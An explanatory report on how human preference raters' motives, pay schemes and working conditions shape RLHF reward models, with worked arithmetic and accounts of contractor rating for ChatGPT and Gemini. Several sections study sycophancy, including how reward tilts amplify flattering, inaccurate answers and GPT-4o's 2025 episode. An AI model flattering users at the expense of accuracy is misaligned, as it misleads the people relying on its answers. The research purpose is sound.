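# Annotator motivations and self-presentation in preference data for language models

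## How human ratings become training data, and where a rater's motives enter

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on a vast amount of existing writing, which gives it knowledge and fluency but little tendency to answer requests helpfully. People then compare two answers to the same request and record which is better, and developers use many thousands of these records to train the model toward the kind of answer people chose. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A *rater* is anyone whose judgement of a model's output a developer records. A *preference label* is the recorded judgement, and a *preference dataset* is a collection of prompts (the requests), candidate answers and labels.

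Raters have their own reasons for rating as they do. Some need the money, some fear losing their place on a project, some want to appear knowledgeable or kind, and some have views on how chatbots should behave. The training procedure treats every label as evidence about the answers alone. Researchers have a fair amount of theory about how much these motives affect the labels and, through them, the behaviour of models. They also have a good deal of evidence from surveys and other labelling work, but relatively little from preference rating itself.

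### From a choice to a trained model

In *Lecture 2* of a public course on RLHF, Lambert gives a simple example. The prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. The rater picks an answer explaining that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones over an answer that mentions light, the atmosphere "and stuff".

Raters are often asked how strongly they prefer an answer, as well as which one they prefer. *Preference Data*, a textbook chapter by Lambert, describes the eight-point scale that Anthropic used in its early work on the chatbot Claude. The scale ran from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other and allowed no tie. Before training, the developers reduced each rating to a plain choice, so a slight preference counted the same as a strong one. Datasets preserve even less about the reasons for a choice. According to *Rater State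 Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), an outside analyst can usually find the prompt, the answers and the label, often a timestamp and sometimes a code for the rater, but usually not the rater's workload, breaks or earlier tasks.

From these choices the developer trains a *reward model*, a second model that gives any answer a single number, its reward, as a prediction of how highly people would rate it. The link between rewards and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

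$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B. On the right, $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two rewards, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to every reward changes nothing. The formula also runs backwards. If a share $p$ of raters choose A, the gap that fits their choices is

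$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In practice, few pairs get enough labels to compute a share. The developer instead adjusts the reward model to minimize −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) across the pairs. This quantity is close to zero when the chosen answer has a much higher reward, and large when the rejected answer does. Because the same model has to fit every pair, it learns to reward features that chosen answers share, such as accuracy or a clear layout. If raters tend to choose flattering answers, it learns to reward flattery too.

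The last stage changes the language model itself. It produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour. In the ideal case the new probability of an answer $y$ is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability before this stage and λ is the strength of the penalty. A reward gap of Δ between two answers thus multiplies the odds between them by $e^{\Delta/\lambda}$. With a weak penalty, a small gap in reward becomes a large difference in behaviour.

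Developers also use labels from other models and, in fields such as mathematics, programs that test answers. According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is not publicly known.

### Who rates, and what they get from it

*Crowdworkers* take small tasks through an open marketplace such as Mechanical Turk or Prolific. They get a modest sum for each task and can stop when they like. *Contractors* work on a continuing rating project that a data company runs for an AI developer, usually without being the developer's employees. They are paid, and they can lose their place on the project. The client inspects their work as it arrives. A typical contract that Lambert describes is worth about half a million dollars and delivers weekly batches over six weeks, and the client expects to discard more of the early batches than the later ones. *Expert raters*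 are professionals, such as doctors or lawyers, who write or grade answers in their own field. They are scarce, cost more, and bring their professional standards and reputation to the work.

Ordinary users make up the remaining group. They click a thumbs-up, or choose between two answers that a chatbot shows side by side. They get the conversation itself, and perhaps the hope of a better product. They have no pay or contract, so a developer cannot discipline them through pay. *Users as Annotators* (2025) instead proposes showing users answers from a stronger and a weaker model, and giving more weight to the ratings of users who tend to pick the stronger model's answers.

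Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, group Scale AI and Surge AI, data companies with managed workforces, with the marketplace Prolific as "crowdworkers". The difference between the two kinds of workforce matters for motives because a worker who can leave after ten minutes has less reason to please a reviewer than one who hopes to be on the same project next month. Most academic experiments recruit from marketplaces, while Lambert reports that professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular models.

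### What a rater may want

The effect of pay on a rater's choice between two answers depends on the payment rule. A flat fee per task rewards speed, whereas a bonus for matching other raters rewards guessing correctly what they will choose. Wanting to keep the job is a separate motive, because someone else decides whether the rater stays. A contractor who fears removal has reason to choose the answer a reviewer would approve, whatever she thinks of it herself.

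Saving effort leads to what survey researchers call *satisficing*, a word they took from the economist Herbert Simon. In an early statement of the idea, *Satisficing*, Krosnick and Alwin (1987) observed that surveys demand hard thinking for little apparent reward, and proposed that many people therefore give an answer that is just good enough. They expected more satisficing on difficult questions and toward the end of an interview.

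Krosnick and Alwin also listed reasons why people do make the effort. These include intellectual challenge, self-expression and altruism, which belong under interest or meaning because the rater finds the task absorbing or thinks it worth doing. Another reason is the wish to help manufacturers make better products and governments make better policy. The equivalent for a rater is *steering*, or choosing an answer to influence what the model will later do. Steering depends on what the rater believes the developer will do with the label (its *downstream use*), and that belief can be wrong.

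The remaining motive is the wish to look good, to others or to oneself. Psychologists call the resulting tendency in people's answers *social desirability bias*, and have long divided it into those two kinds. Paulhus (1984), in *Two-Component Models of Socially Desirable Responding*, ran a factor analysis, which finds items that rise and fall together, on the questionnaires then in common use. It found two main factors: *impression management*, in which people deliberately shape their answers for an audience, and *self-deception*, in which they sincerely believe their flattering answers.

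Suppose a user shows a chatbot a weak poem, and a rater must choose between a reply that criticizes it frankly and one that praises it warmly. One rater likes the praise better but picks the criticism because a reviewer will see her choice and she wants to seem rigorous, which is called impression management. Another picks the criticism because he sincerely thinks of himself as someone who values frankness, although as a user he would have preferred the praise. A third reads neither reply and clicks on the left one, which happens to be the criticism. The three labels are identical, and would differ only if the conditions changed. Privacy should change the first rater's choice but not the second's, while a shorter shift might get the third to read the replies.

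Markle and Wang (2026), in *Myths and realities*, repeat a claim from earlier work on personality tests that people deliberately fake answers only if they think it necessary, feel able to do it, and value the result. Suspicious patterns were rare in their own data from 4,729 college students, whose answers carried no personal consequences. A contractor under review plausibly meets all three conditions, while an anonymous user clicking a thumbs-up meets almost none. This comparison is an inference from tests on students, and the patterns Markle and Wang looked for, such as very fast completion, are imperfect signs of faking.

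### Four steps to an answer

Survey methodology, the study of how to collect accurate answers from people, has a standard account of what happens between a question and a reply. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, a paper addressed to machine-learning researchers, argue that this account also applies to labelling. They concede that a survey mostly asks people about themselves and ends when the questions run out, while a labelling task asks for repeated judgements on outside objects. But a question such as "which of these answers is more helpful?" asks for an opinion, and survey researchers have found opinions the hardest to measure.

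The account has four steps: comprehension, retrieval, judgement and response. People can go back or skip a step.

At the comprehension stage, the rater takes in the instructions and both answers. Raters who want to save effort start doing so here. Survey respondents tend not to read instructions or click on definitions, especially when they think they already understand the idea. A contractor afraid of losing the job would instead study the guidelines closely, but possibly to work out which answer the client wants rather than which is better.

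Retrieval means recalling or looking up information relevant to the choice. A rater comparing two answers about a drug dose might remember the correct dose or, since most raters have a browser, search for it. A flat fee does not pay for the extra time spent checking, so raters who want to earn more or save effort have a reason to skip it. Raters who are interested in the question have a reason to check, and an expert may already know the dose.

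The rater then combines all this into a judgement. Sincere self-flattery enters at this step because it shapes the rater's actual opinion. Context also enters here, because people often have no settled opinion and form one on the spot from the wording and the preceding items. When an answer has no opinion behind it at all, survey researchers call it a non-attitude.

At the response step, the rater records their view by clicking an answer. Impression management, fear of a reviewer and steering all act here, because each may lead the rater to record a view they don't hold. The wish to avoid effort can do the same. Eckman and colleagues describe *motivated misreporting*, in which respondents who notice that "yes" brings follow-up questions learn to say "no". If a rating screen required a written explanation for every answer marked unsafe, raters would have the same reason to stop marking answers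 as unsafe.

Knowing where a rater's motive enters the process helps a developer choose a remedy that could work. Better instructions can correct a misunderstanding, but they don't help when a rater understood the task and still chose a different answer from the one it called for.

The evidence that this account carries over to labels is limited. Eckman and colleagues present most of their claims as hypotheses, and the tests they cite come largely from the labelling of offensive posts. In one experiment, researchers showed labellers the same tweets using five screen designs. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter report that labellers marked 52% to 59% of the tweets as offensive, depending on the design, and 27% to 34% as hate speech. Models trained on the different sets of labels also differed in accuracy by two or three points. In another study, labellers flagged fewer tweets as they went on. Either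 boredom or a changing sense of what counts as offensive would explain this, and the study could not separate the two. These results establish that labels depend on more than the item being labelled, but they do not isolate a motive. Eckman and colleagues call for a better understanding of what moves people to do this work.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

The kind of motive matters more than the number of raters it affects, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 70% of careful raters prefer answer A to answer B. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward gap is ln(0.70/0.30), or 0.85. If 30% of raters instead answer at random, perhaps because they are hurrying, A's share falls to 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 50% = 64%, and the gap shrinks to 0.58. In general, if a share $g$ of raters answer at random, the majority's lead over 50% is multiplied by 1 − $g$, so the preferred answer stays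 ahead unless every rater is guessing.

In a second pair, one answer flatters the user, and 45% of careful raters prefer it. The gap is −0.20, so the plainer answer should rank higher. Suppose 20% of raters always choose the flattering answer, for whatever reason. Its share becomes 0.8 × 45% + 20% = 56%, the gap becomes +0.24, and the order reverses. Fewer raters departed from careful judgment than in the first case, and just over 9% would have been enough to reverse the order.

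More data helps in the first case, where errors are random and average out, but makes the second worse, because errors that favour one kind of answer do not. With 100 labels, chance moves a share by about five percentage points, so 56% might still pass for a tie. With 10,000 labels, chance moves it by only about half a point, so the same 56% looks to the developer like solid evidence that people prefer flattery.

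The table shows how each pair affects the trained model, assuming that the model could give only these two answers, gave each half the time before training, and was trained with a penalty λ of 0.2.

| Answer and raters | Share of labels | Inferred reward gap | Trained model gives this answer | Two raters agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A, careful raters only | 70% | 0.85 | 99% | 58.0% |
| Answer A, 30% answer at random | 64% | 0.58 | 95% | 53.9% |
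| Flattering answer, careful raters only | 45% | −0.20 | 27% | 50.5% |
| Flattering answer, 20% always choose it | 56% | 0.24 | 77% | 50.7% |

Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels support the arithmetic for random error. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model still picked the better answer on a standard test 80% of the time when a quarter of its training labels were random, and 72% of the time when three quarters were. Its accuracy fell to near chance, 53%, only when all the labels were random. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a test in which simulated noise reversed about a third of 300,000 labels. The scaling trend predicted by theory still held, though slightly less cleanly, and the suggested remedy was to collect more comparisons.

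The noise in both experiments was random by design, but real carelessness may not be. Krosnick and Alwin studied a survey that asked people to rate the importance of 13 qualities in a child. Nearly one in ten gave all 13 the same rating, and less educated respondents, who differentiated least, also tended to rate everything near the top of the scale. Removing the respondents who differentiated least moved the correlation between valuing independence and valuing conformity from −0.12 to as far as −0.47, so their shortcut had hidden most of the opposition between the two values. In preference data, a hurried rater who picks the left-hand answer adds only noise if the software shuffles the positions, but one who picks the longer answer biases every label toward length.

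Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe the general case. If a fraction $f$ of labels come from raters under some influence, and the influence shifts their probability of choosing an answer by δ, the overall share choosing that answer shifts by $f$δ, however many labels there are. (In the flattery example, $f$ is 0.2 and δ is 0.55, which gives the 11 points.) They also point out that contractors often share a vendor, a region and a schedule, so their errors may be correlated. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the developer has the equivalent of about 48 independent raters. The influence they consider is distress from disturbing material, and they offer a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. Nobody has yet measured such a correlation among preference raters.

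Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) provide some direct evidence about the later stages in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They define *sycophancy* as a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. For factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's reply, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses earned a higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. They then had a language model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Generating more candidates increased sycophancy on the prompts where reward favored agreement and reduced it on the others.

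This confirms that a tilt in the reward affects behaviour, but not where the tilt came from. Raters may like answers that seem supportive, or they may share the user's mistake and choose answers they believe. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared mistakes matter, the tilt should be strongest where the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, as every ordinary chatbot user does when rating a reply.

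A developer who checks whether raters agree may catch random answering but miss a consistent preference for flattery. In the table, random answering cuts agreement between two raters from 58.0% to 53.9%, a drop that someone would notice. The raters who always choose flattery leave agreement almost unchanged, and if every rater did so, agreement would be perfect. Golden questions, which are tasks with a known answer that developers mix in among the others, have the same weakness, because a rater who always favours flattery passes every one in which neither answer flatters.

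## Paying preference raters by the quality of their answers

Golden questions can catch a rater who isn't reading, though they miss one who steadily favours flattery. Two papers by overlapping teams work out how a company that buys ratings might also pay in a way that makes reading worth the rater's time. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of checking raters and of basing their pay on the results. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to other kinds of check and tries one of them on paid raters.

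### The model

Both papers start from the *principal–agent model*, which economists use for jobs where the employer cannot see how hard the worker is trying. Here the company is the principal and the rater is the agent. The company announces a payment rule, the rater decides how much care to take by weighing money against effort, and the company checks *n* of the answers and pays accordingly. Neither side is assumed to be malicious.

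Liu, Wang and colleagues reduce care to one number, *q*, the share of comparisons the rater attends to. On those, her label follows the preferences of the population, so if 70% of people prefer answer A, she picks A with probability 0.7. On the rest she flips a coin. If the company pays her *w*, the two sides end up with

$$\text{rater: } U(w) - E(q) \qquad\qquad \text{company: } V(q) - w$$

where *U*(*w*) is what the money is worth to her, *E*(*q*) is what the effort costs her, and *V*(*q*) is what labels of that quality are worth to the company. The rater dislikes risk, and she turns the job down if her alternatives are better.

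If the company could see *q*, its ideal contract would require the level of care at which *V*(*q*) most exceeds the wage needed to compensate the rater, and would pay that wage. In practice, the company sees only the results of checking *n* answers, and careful work sometimes fails the check. A risk-averse rater wants extra pay for bearing that risk, and this premium is roughly what the company loses compared with the ideal contract. A rater who didn't mind risk would want no premium, so checking a single answer would be enough.

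### What to check

The usual check is to have an expert label some of the same pairs and count how often the two agree. This works for pictures of cats. It works badly for preferences, because a careful rater may simply have a different opinion from the expert. In the model, the chance that they agree is

$$\frac{1 + c\,q}{2}, \qquad c = \text{average of } 4\left(p - \tfrac12\right)\left(p_e - \tfrac12\right)$$

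where *p* is the probability that an attentive rater picks answer A and $p_e$ is the probability that the expert does. Suppose both are 0.6. Then *c* is 0.04, and a rater who reads everything agrees with the expert 52% of the time, while one who reads nothing agrees 50% of the time. To tell these two apart with a 2.5% chance of error in each direction, the company would need to check nearly 10,000 answers. If both probabilities are 0.9, the attentive rater agrees 82% of the time and a few dozen checks are plenty.

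The cost of expert checking depends on how many real comparisons are close calls. To measure this, Liu, Wang and colleagues estimated *p* for each pair in four public preference datasets, using reward model predictions for PKU-SafeRLHF and Skywork, human scores for HelpSteer, and GPT-4 scores for UltraFeedback. They then calculated the lowest error rate that any test could achieve, even one that knew every *p* exactly. In three of the datasets, reducing errors to a reasonable level took between 100 and 500 checked answers. Skywork needed far fewer because most of its pairs have a clear winner. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, checking her every week could mean re-labelling several hundred of them, and a company with enough expert time for that could have the experts do the rating instead.

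Their alternative is the *self-consistency check*. The company shows the rater some pairs a second time and counts how often she repeats her choice. In their model this happens with probability

$$\frac{1 + (1-\delta)\,q}{2}$$

where δ measures how unstable an attentive rater's answers are. If δ is zero, she always repeats herself on pairs she attends to. The formula contains no *p*, so close pairs are as useful as clear ones and the company needs no expert.

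This advantage depends on where disagreement comes from. The formula treats a 60–40 split as a disagreement between people with firm preferences, but each person could also be inconsistent. If every attentive rater picks A six times in ten, she repeats her choice 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, the same figure that made the expert check fail. The four datasets can't show which explanation is right, because Liu, Wang and colleagues used them only to estimate the split. Their results for self-consistency come from simulated raters with assumed values of δ, from 0 to 0.2 in the main robustness test. The true value could be estimated from audits of people who actually answered twice, which a later section covers.

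Golden questions avoid the problem by using only pairs whose answer is not in doubt. Liu, Cai and colleagues derive two requirements from the theory. The answer must be certain, or the company will penalize honest differences of opinion. The question must also look like all the others, because a rater who can spot it will read that one and skip the rest. They suggest selecting the pairs on which a reward model is most confident, then having human experts filter the list. When they took the most confident 10% of pairs in each of six preference datasets, the reward model's choice matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time in most of the datasets. They recommend using between a few tens and a hundred golden questions, since raters can learn to recognize a small set.

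They also ran an experiment with 90 raters on Prolific. Each rater chose the safer answer in nine pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. Two of the nine pairs were checks, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 of the raters, the checks were golden questions. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added line telling them which answer to select, a common attention check in surveys. Among raters with golden questions, those who passed matched the recorded answer on 92.2% of the remaining pairs, and those who failed matched it on 81.1%. With the added line, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%.

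The golden questions therefore separated good raters from poor ones somewhat better, by 11 points against 7. But each person judged only seven ordinary pairs, so 11 points is less than one answer per person, and splitting 45 people into those who passed and those who failed leaves small groups. Everyone could also earn the same bonus, so the experiment shows whether the checks identify careful raters, but not whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

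### One bonus or a sliding scale

Suppose a company shows a rater some pairs twice and pays a bonus if at least 80% of the repeats match. She attends with probability *q* each time she sees a pair, always gives the same answer when she attends, and otherwise flips a coin. She attends to both showings with probability *q*², and then her answers match. Otherwise they match half the time. Her answers therefore match (1 + *q*²)/2 of the time, which is 90.5% for a careful rater with *q* = 0.9 and 62.5% for a careless one with *q* = 0.5.

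This differs slightly from the formula of Liu, Wang and colleagues, in which the pair determines whether the rater pays attention. Such a rater reads some pairs both times and guesses at the others both times, perhaps because they are long or dull. If her answers are perfectly stable, she matches herself (1 + *q*)/2 of the time. The table gives the chance, for each rater, that the 80% rule produces the wrong result, either withholding the bonus from a careful rater or paying it to a careless one.

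| Rater | Repeats that match | Misjudged with 10 repeats | Misjudged with 50 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful (*q* = 0.9), lapses at random | 90.5% | 6.2% | 0.6% |
| Careless (*q* = 0.5), lapses at random | 62.5% | 21.1% | 0.6% |
| Careful (*q* = 0.9), skips the same pairs | 95% | 1.2% | under 0.1% |
| Careless (*q* = 0.5), skips the same pairs | 75% | 52.6% | 26.2% |

With ten repeats, the careless rater who lapses at random wins the bonus about a fifth of the time. Fifty repeats nearly eliminate both mistakes. But if she skips the same pairs each time, she still wins the bonus a quarter of the time after fifty repeats, so a company that sets a threshold needs to know whether its raters lapse at random or on the same pairs, as well as how often they lapse.

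The table treats *q* as fixed, but the rater chooses it, which is the point of the contract. With 50 repeats, a rater at *q* = 0.9 has a 0.6% chance of missing the bonus. If the company increases the repeats to 500 and keeps the 80% threshold, luck matters less, so she can lower *q* to about 0.83 with the same risk. To keep her at 0.9, the company must raise the threshold, which again puts her close enough to it that she could miss the bonus through bad luck.

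This is why a single bonus approaches the ideal contract slowly. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that with *n* checked answers the company's shortfall shrinks in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n \log n}} \;\text{ for a single bonus,} \qquad \frac{1}{n} \;\text{ for linear pay.}$$

Under linear pay, each matching repeat earns the rater a little more, so one unlucky answer costs a little rather than the whole bonus. Going from 100 checks to 1,000 divides the shortfall by 10 under linear pay and by about 3.9 under a single bonus. No other kind of contract improves faster than the linear one. Earlier work by Frick, Iijima and Ishii had found that a single bonus was best and that its shortfall shrank exponentially, but in their model the worker could choose only among a few levels of effort, such as careful and careless, and so could not ease off slightly.

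These results are for large *n* and describe how fast each shortfall shrinks as checks accumulate. They don't establish which is smaller at 20 checks. Liu, Cai and colleagues extend the bonus result to a broad family of checks, including scores for written answers, and find that the bonus has one advantage over linear pay, in that its threshold shows the rater what standard the company expects.

### What pay did to real workers

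The theory assumes that people take more or less care depending on how they are paid. Experiments on Mechanical Turk have tested this with other kinds of work, and the early results were discouraging. Mason and Watts (2009) paid a fixed amount per task and let people do as many as they liked. Higher pay led people to do more tasks but not to do them better. Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) had workers classify the content of websites under fourteen incentive schemes, and most of the schemes made little difference to accuracy.

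Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, set out to explain such results. They paid 1,000 workers a base rate of 50 cents each to find spelling mistakes in an article of 500 to 700 words with 20 planted mistakes. Some workers could earn an extra dollar by finding 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. Others got the extra dollar regardless of how they did, and a third group heard nothing about a bonus. Workers in both bonus groups found 1.3 more mistakes on average than those in the third group, but the quality bonus cost less, with total pay of about 97 cents per worker compared with $1.50 for the unconditional bonus.

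In a standard principal–agent model, a guaranteed dollar buys no extra care. Ho and colleagues suspected that workers did not see any of their pay as guaranteed, since anyone who posts a task on Mechanical Turk can reject the work, and a rejection costs the worker both the fee and some reputation. So they told half of the workers in each group that finding a single mistake would secure the base payment. Among those with no bonus, this promise lowered the number of mistakes found by 1.5. Fear of rejection had been doing as much for quality as the dollar did. In the notation used above, the worker maximizes

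$$B \cdot P(\text{paid} \mid q) + b \cdot P(\text{bonus} \mid q) - E(q)$$

where *B* is the base payment, *b* is the bonus, and both probabilities are what the worker believes them to be.

Workers' beliefs about the bonus also mattered. Ho and colleagues promised some workers a dollar for finding five mistakes, and others a dollar for finding 25% of the mistakes that other workers found. There were 20 planted mistakes, so the second target was at most five. The workers with the vaguer target still found 1.9 more mistakes, perhaps because they guessed that their target was higher. Liu, Wang and colleagues assume that a rater knows the rule and the odds, but these workers knew neither.

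The size of the bonus explains part of the earlier disappointing results. In the proofreading task, a five-cent bonus had no effect, but across the amounts tested, workers found 1.4 more mistakes for each extra dollar. Shaw, Horton and Chen had offered three cents on top of thirty. Mason and Watts had given workers extra instructions, which may have shown them how much work was enough, so that higher pay gave them no reason to do more.

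The rest of the explanation is the kind of task. Ho and colleagues tested a one-dollar quality bonus on four kinds of task, and compared its effect with whether slower workers did better than faster ones when there was no bonus.

| Task | Do workers who take longer do better? | Effect of the quality bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | Yes, 0.42 more mistakes found per minute | 1.3 more mistakes found |
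| Spotting differences between images | Yes, 0.17 more correct answers per minute | More correct answers than under any flat payment |
| Transcribing handwriting | No | No clear effect |
| Transcribing accented speech | No | No clear effect |

Workers without a bonus already got 95.2% of the words right in the handwriting task, which left little room for improvement. They got only 75.4% right in the speech task, but a one-dollar bonus didn't help people make out words they couldn't otherwise understand. These results suggest that a bonus improves answers when more effort would improve them. The evidence is limited because it covers only four tasks and time is a rough measure of effort, but an older review of 74 laboratory papers that Ho and colleagues cite had reached the same view.

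When raters compare two chatbot answers, extra time probably improves their judgment on some pairs, as it does in proofreading, but not on others, as in transcription. If the answers disagree about a drug dose, a rater who spends five more minutes can look it up. If they are two poems, five more minutes may change nothing, and a bonus would then only make the rater appear more careful. Ho and colleagues advise employers to run a pilot at flat pay and check whether people who spend more time do better work. For poems, there is no agreed measure of quality to compare with time spent. Their experiments are good evidence that people respond to pay and to the fear of losing it, but provide little evidence about whether that response would improve preference labels.

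The screen design also affects how much effort a careful answer takes. In the tweet-labelling experiment described earlier, Kern, Eckman, Beck and colleagues randomly assigned people to different designs, and the share of flagged tweets varied with the design. One design put the questions about hate speech and offensive language on a single screen, and others separated them. A company that changes its rating screen may therefore change *E*(*q*) without changing the contract, and may also change which answer takes the least effort. A rater who never marks an answer unsafe, because she would then have to explain why, will make the same choice each time and so pass every self-consistency check.

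Position in the session raises a similar difficulty, because the model gives each rater a single *q* for the whole job. If fatigue explains the decline in flagged tweets that Beck and colleagues found, a company that puts all its repeats in the first hour will overestimate how carefully raters label in the fourth.

### Paying for sincerity

A rater who always chooses the longer answer agrees with herself 100% of the time, while the careful rater in the example managed 90.5%. Under linear pay for consistency, the rater who reads nothing therefore earns more. The same is true of a rater who always picks the flattering answer, or who has worked out what the client likes and supplies it. In the model of Liu, Wang and colleagues, label errors are only random, and more data would average those out anyway. Self-consistency checks do not detect systematic errors, which more data does not average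 out, and paying for consistency may encourage them.

Checks against other people's answers have a different fault, which is that they reward conformity. If the bonus depends on matching an expert's label, a sensible rater will try to predict that label. In a study by Harris (2011) that Ho and colleagues cite, bonuses improved workers' judgements of how well résumés fitted a job, but judgements counted as better if they were closer to an experienced recruiter's. When a reward model chooses the golden questions, new raters are paid to agree with a model trained on earlier raters' answers. The damage is limited as long as the answers to those questions are beyond dispute, which is why Liu, Cai and colleagues insist on certainty. The bonus then gives raters a reason to be sincere on the other pairs only because they can't tell which pairs are golden questions.

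Of Shaw, Horton and Chen's four schemes that tied pay to quality, only the one that punished workers for disagreeing with others clearly beat the control group. Punishing disagreement is harmless when the question is about what a website contains, but on a question of taste it would teach people to hide unusual opinions.

*Peer prediction*, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, is an attempt to pay raters based on other raters' answers without encouraging conformity. In the version called the peer truth serum, a rater earns money for matching another rater, and earns more when the matching answer is rare. Suppose raters generally choose the more flattering answer 80% of the time and the franker one 20% of the time, and a match pays 1 divided by that answer's usual share. Matching on the flattering answer then pays 1.25, and matching on the frank one pays 5. A rater who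 sincerely prefers the frank answer in a pair takes her own preference as a sign that others are somewhat likelier than usual to choose it, say 30%. She can then expect to earn 0.3 × 5 = 1.50 by choosing the frank answer and 0.7 × 1.25 = 0.88 by choosing the flattering one. If every match paid the same, she would choose the flattering answer because she thinks another rater is more likely to choose it.

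*Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* reports experiments in which this bonus corrected biases that workers shared and raised accuracy by up to 80%. But the experiments tested whether people reported facts more accurately, and a preference has no right answer to measure accuracy against.

In Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, a related method, each person gives an answer and guesses what share of others will give each answer. People score higher for answers that turn out more common than predicted. If 30% choose the frank answer and the average guess was 20%, everyone who chose it scores ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41, plus a separate score for guessing well. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues point out that the mathematics relies on large samples, although the earlier tests used small ones. Preference datasets have few labels per pair, so the method suits them badly.

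Both methods also assume that raters agree because they share an honest reaction to the answers, but they could instead share a shortcut, such as picking the longer answer. Suppose the software shuffles the answers, so that each side of the screen wins half the time and a match on either side pays 2. On a pair where careful raters split 70–30, two of them agree 58% of the time and earn 1.16 on average. If everyone picks the longer answer, they always agree and earn 2. The company could fix this by basing payment on how often the longer answer usually wins, but it would first have to know about the shortcut.

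## The contractors who rate ChatGPT and Gemini

Many of the contractors who rate answers from ChatGPT and Gemini say they don't know how the company will judge their work, although the theory of bonus contracts assumes that raters do. Most public information about their work comes from interviews by journalists and a union in 2025 and 2026, and from a few leaked documents. These accounts describe tight time limits, unfamiliar subjects, pressure to agree with colleagues, and ratings that contractors handed to a chatbot or got wrong on purpose. Each of these should change the labels in a particular way, but chatbot use is the only one researchers have measured at any scale, and they measured it among participants in research studies.

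### Project Lily

In September 2026 the technology news site 404 Media published leaked material about a rating project at OpenAI. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of contractors who read real conversations between users and ChatGPT. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads the user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation. The screen omits the username but may include a summary of what the user has asked before and where he may live. The contractor then summarizes what she thinks the user wants, and rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT's answers.

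The summary makes it harder for raters to skip the reading. It also lets a reviewer tell a rater who misunderstood the request from one who understood it but judged the answers badly.

According to one instruction guide, an excellent answer is accurate, helpful and written in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Other documents show contractors training ChatGPT to stop presenting itself as human and to be less sycophantic, a fault that the 2025 version of GPT-4o became notorious for. A contractor is therefore supposed to mark down a flattering answer even if she enjoys it. Her label records how well the answer meets OpenAI's standard, which may differ from her own preference or the user's.

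This changes what counts as an error. The rater in the earlier example preferred warm praise for a weak poem but chose the frank criticism because a reviewer would see her choice. On Project Lily, she would be doing her job by making that choice. Fear of the reviewer pushes her toward the project's standard as long as the reviewer has understood it. But the guide doesn't specify how warm "appropriately warm" is, so she can only guess how much warmth the reviewer will accept.

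If the instructions work, contractors should favour flattery less than users do when both rate the same answers. Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about shared mistakes also suggests this, because the contractor did not write the prompt and is less likely to share the user's error. OpenAI could test this by giving both groups the same pairs of answers. Cox's documents contain instructions but no results, so they don't show whether the contractors' ratings made ChatGPT less sycophantic.

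### Time limits and unfamiliar subjects

Varsha Bansal's article in The Guardian is the fullest account of rating for Google. The sociologist Antonio Casilli reposted it in full in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). Bansal interviewed ten current and former raters at GlobalLogic, a Hitachi-owned company that supplies raters for Gemini and for the AI summaries in Google's search results. Pay started at $16 an hour for generalists and $21 for "super raters", many of whom were former teachers or had advanced degrees.

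One worker described the basic task as reading a prompt and two answers, choosing the answer that better fit the guidelines, and recording any violations. She also rated whether each answer was true and whether it cited accurate sources.

Another rater started with 30 minutes for each task. Six months later the limit began to fall, eventually to 15 minutes for reading, fact-checking and rating answers of about 500 words each. Reading two such answers takes about four minutes at an ordinary 240 words a minute, so the new limit cut the time left for checking and rating from about 26 minutes to 11. Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer in Texas, had 10 minutes per task. Rebecca Jackson-Artis was told at first that quality mattered more than quantity, but two months later a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done".

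A rater who runs out of time can still judge tone, length and layout, but is less likely to find a false claim that takes five minutes to look up. Short time limits should therefore bias the labels toward answers that look well made, and collecting more labels under the same limits would not remove the bias. A company could measure it by randomly giving some raters 15 minutes and others 30 for the same pairs, then having specialists check the facts. None of the workers or companies in these reports mentions such a test.

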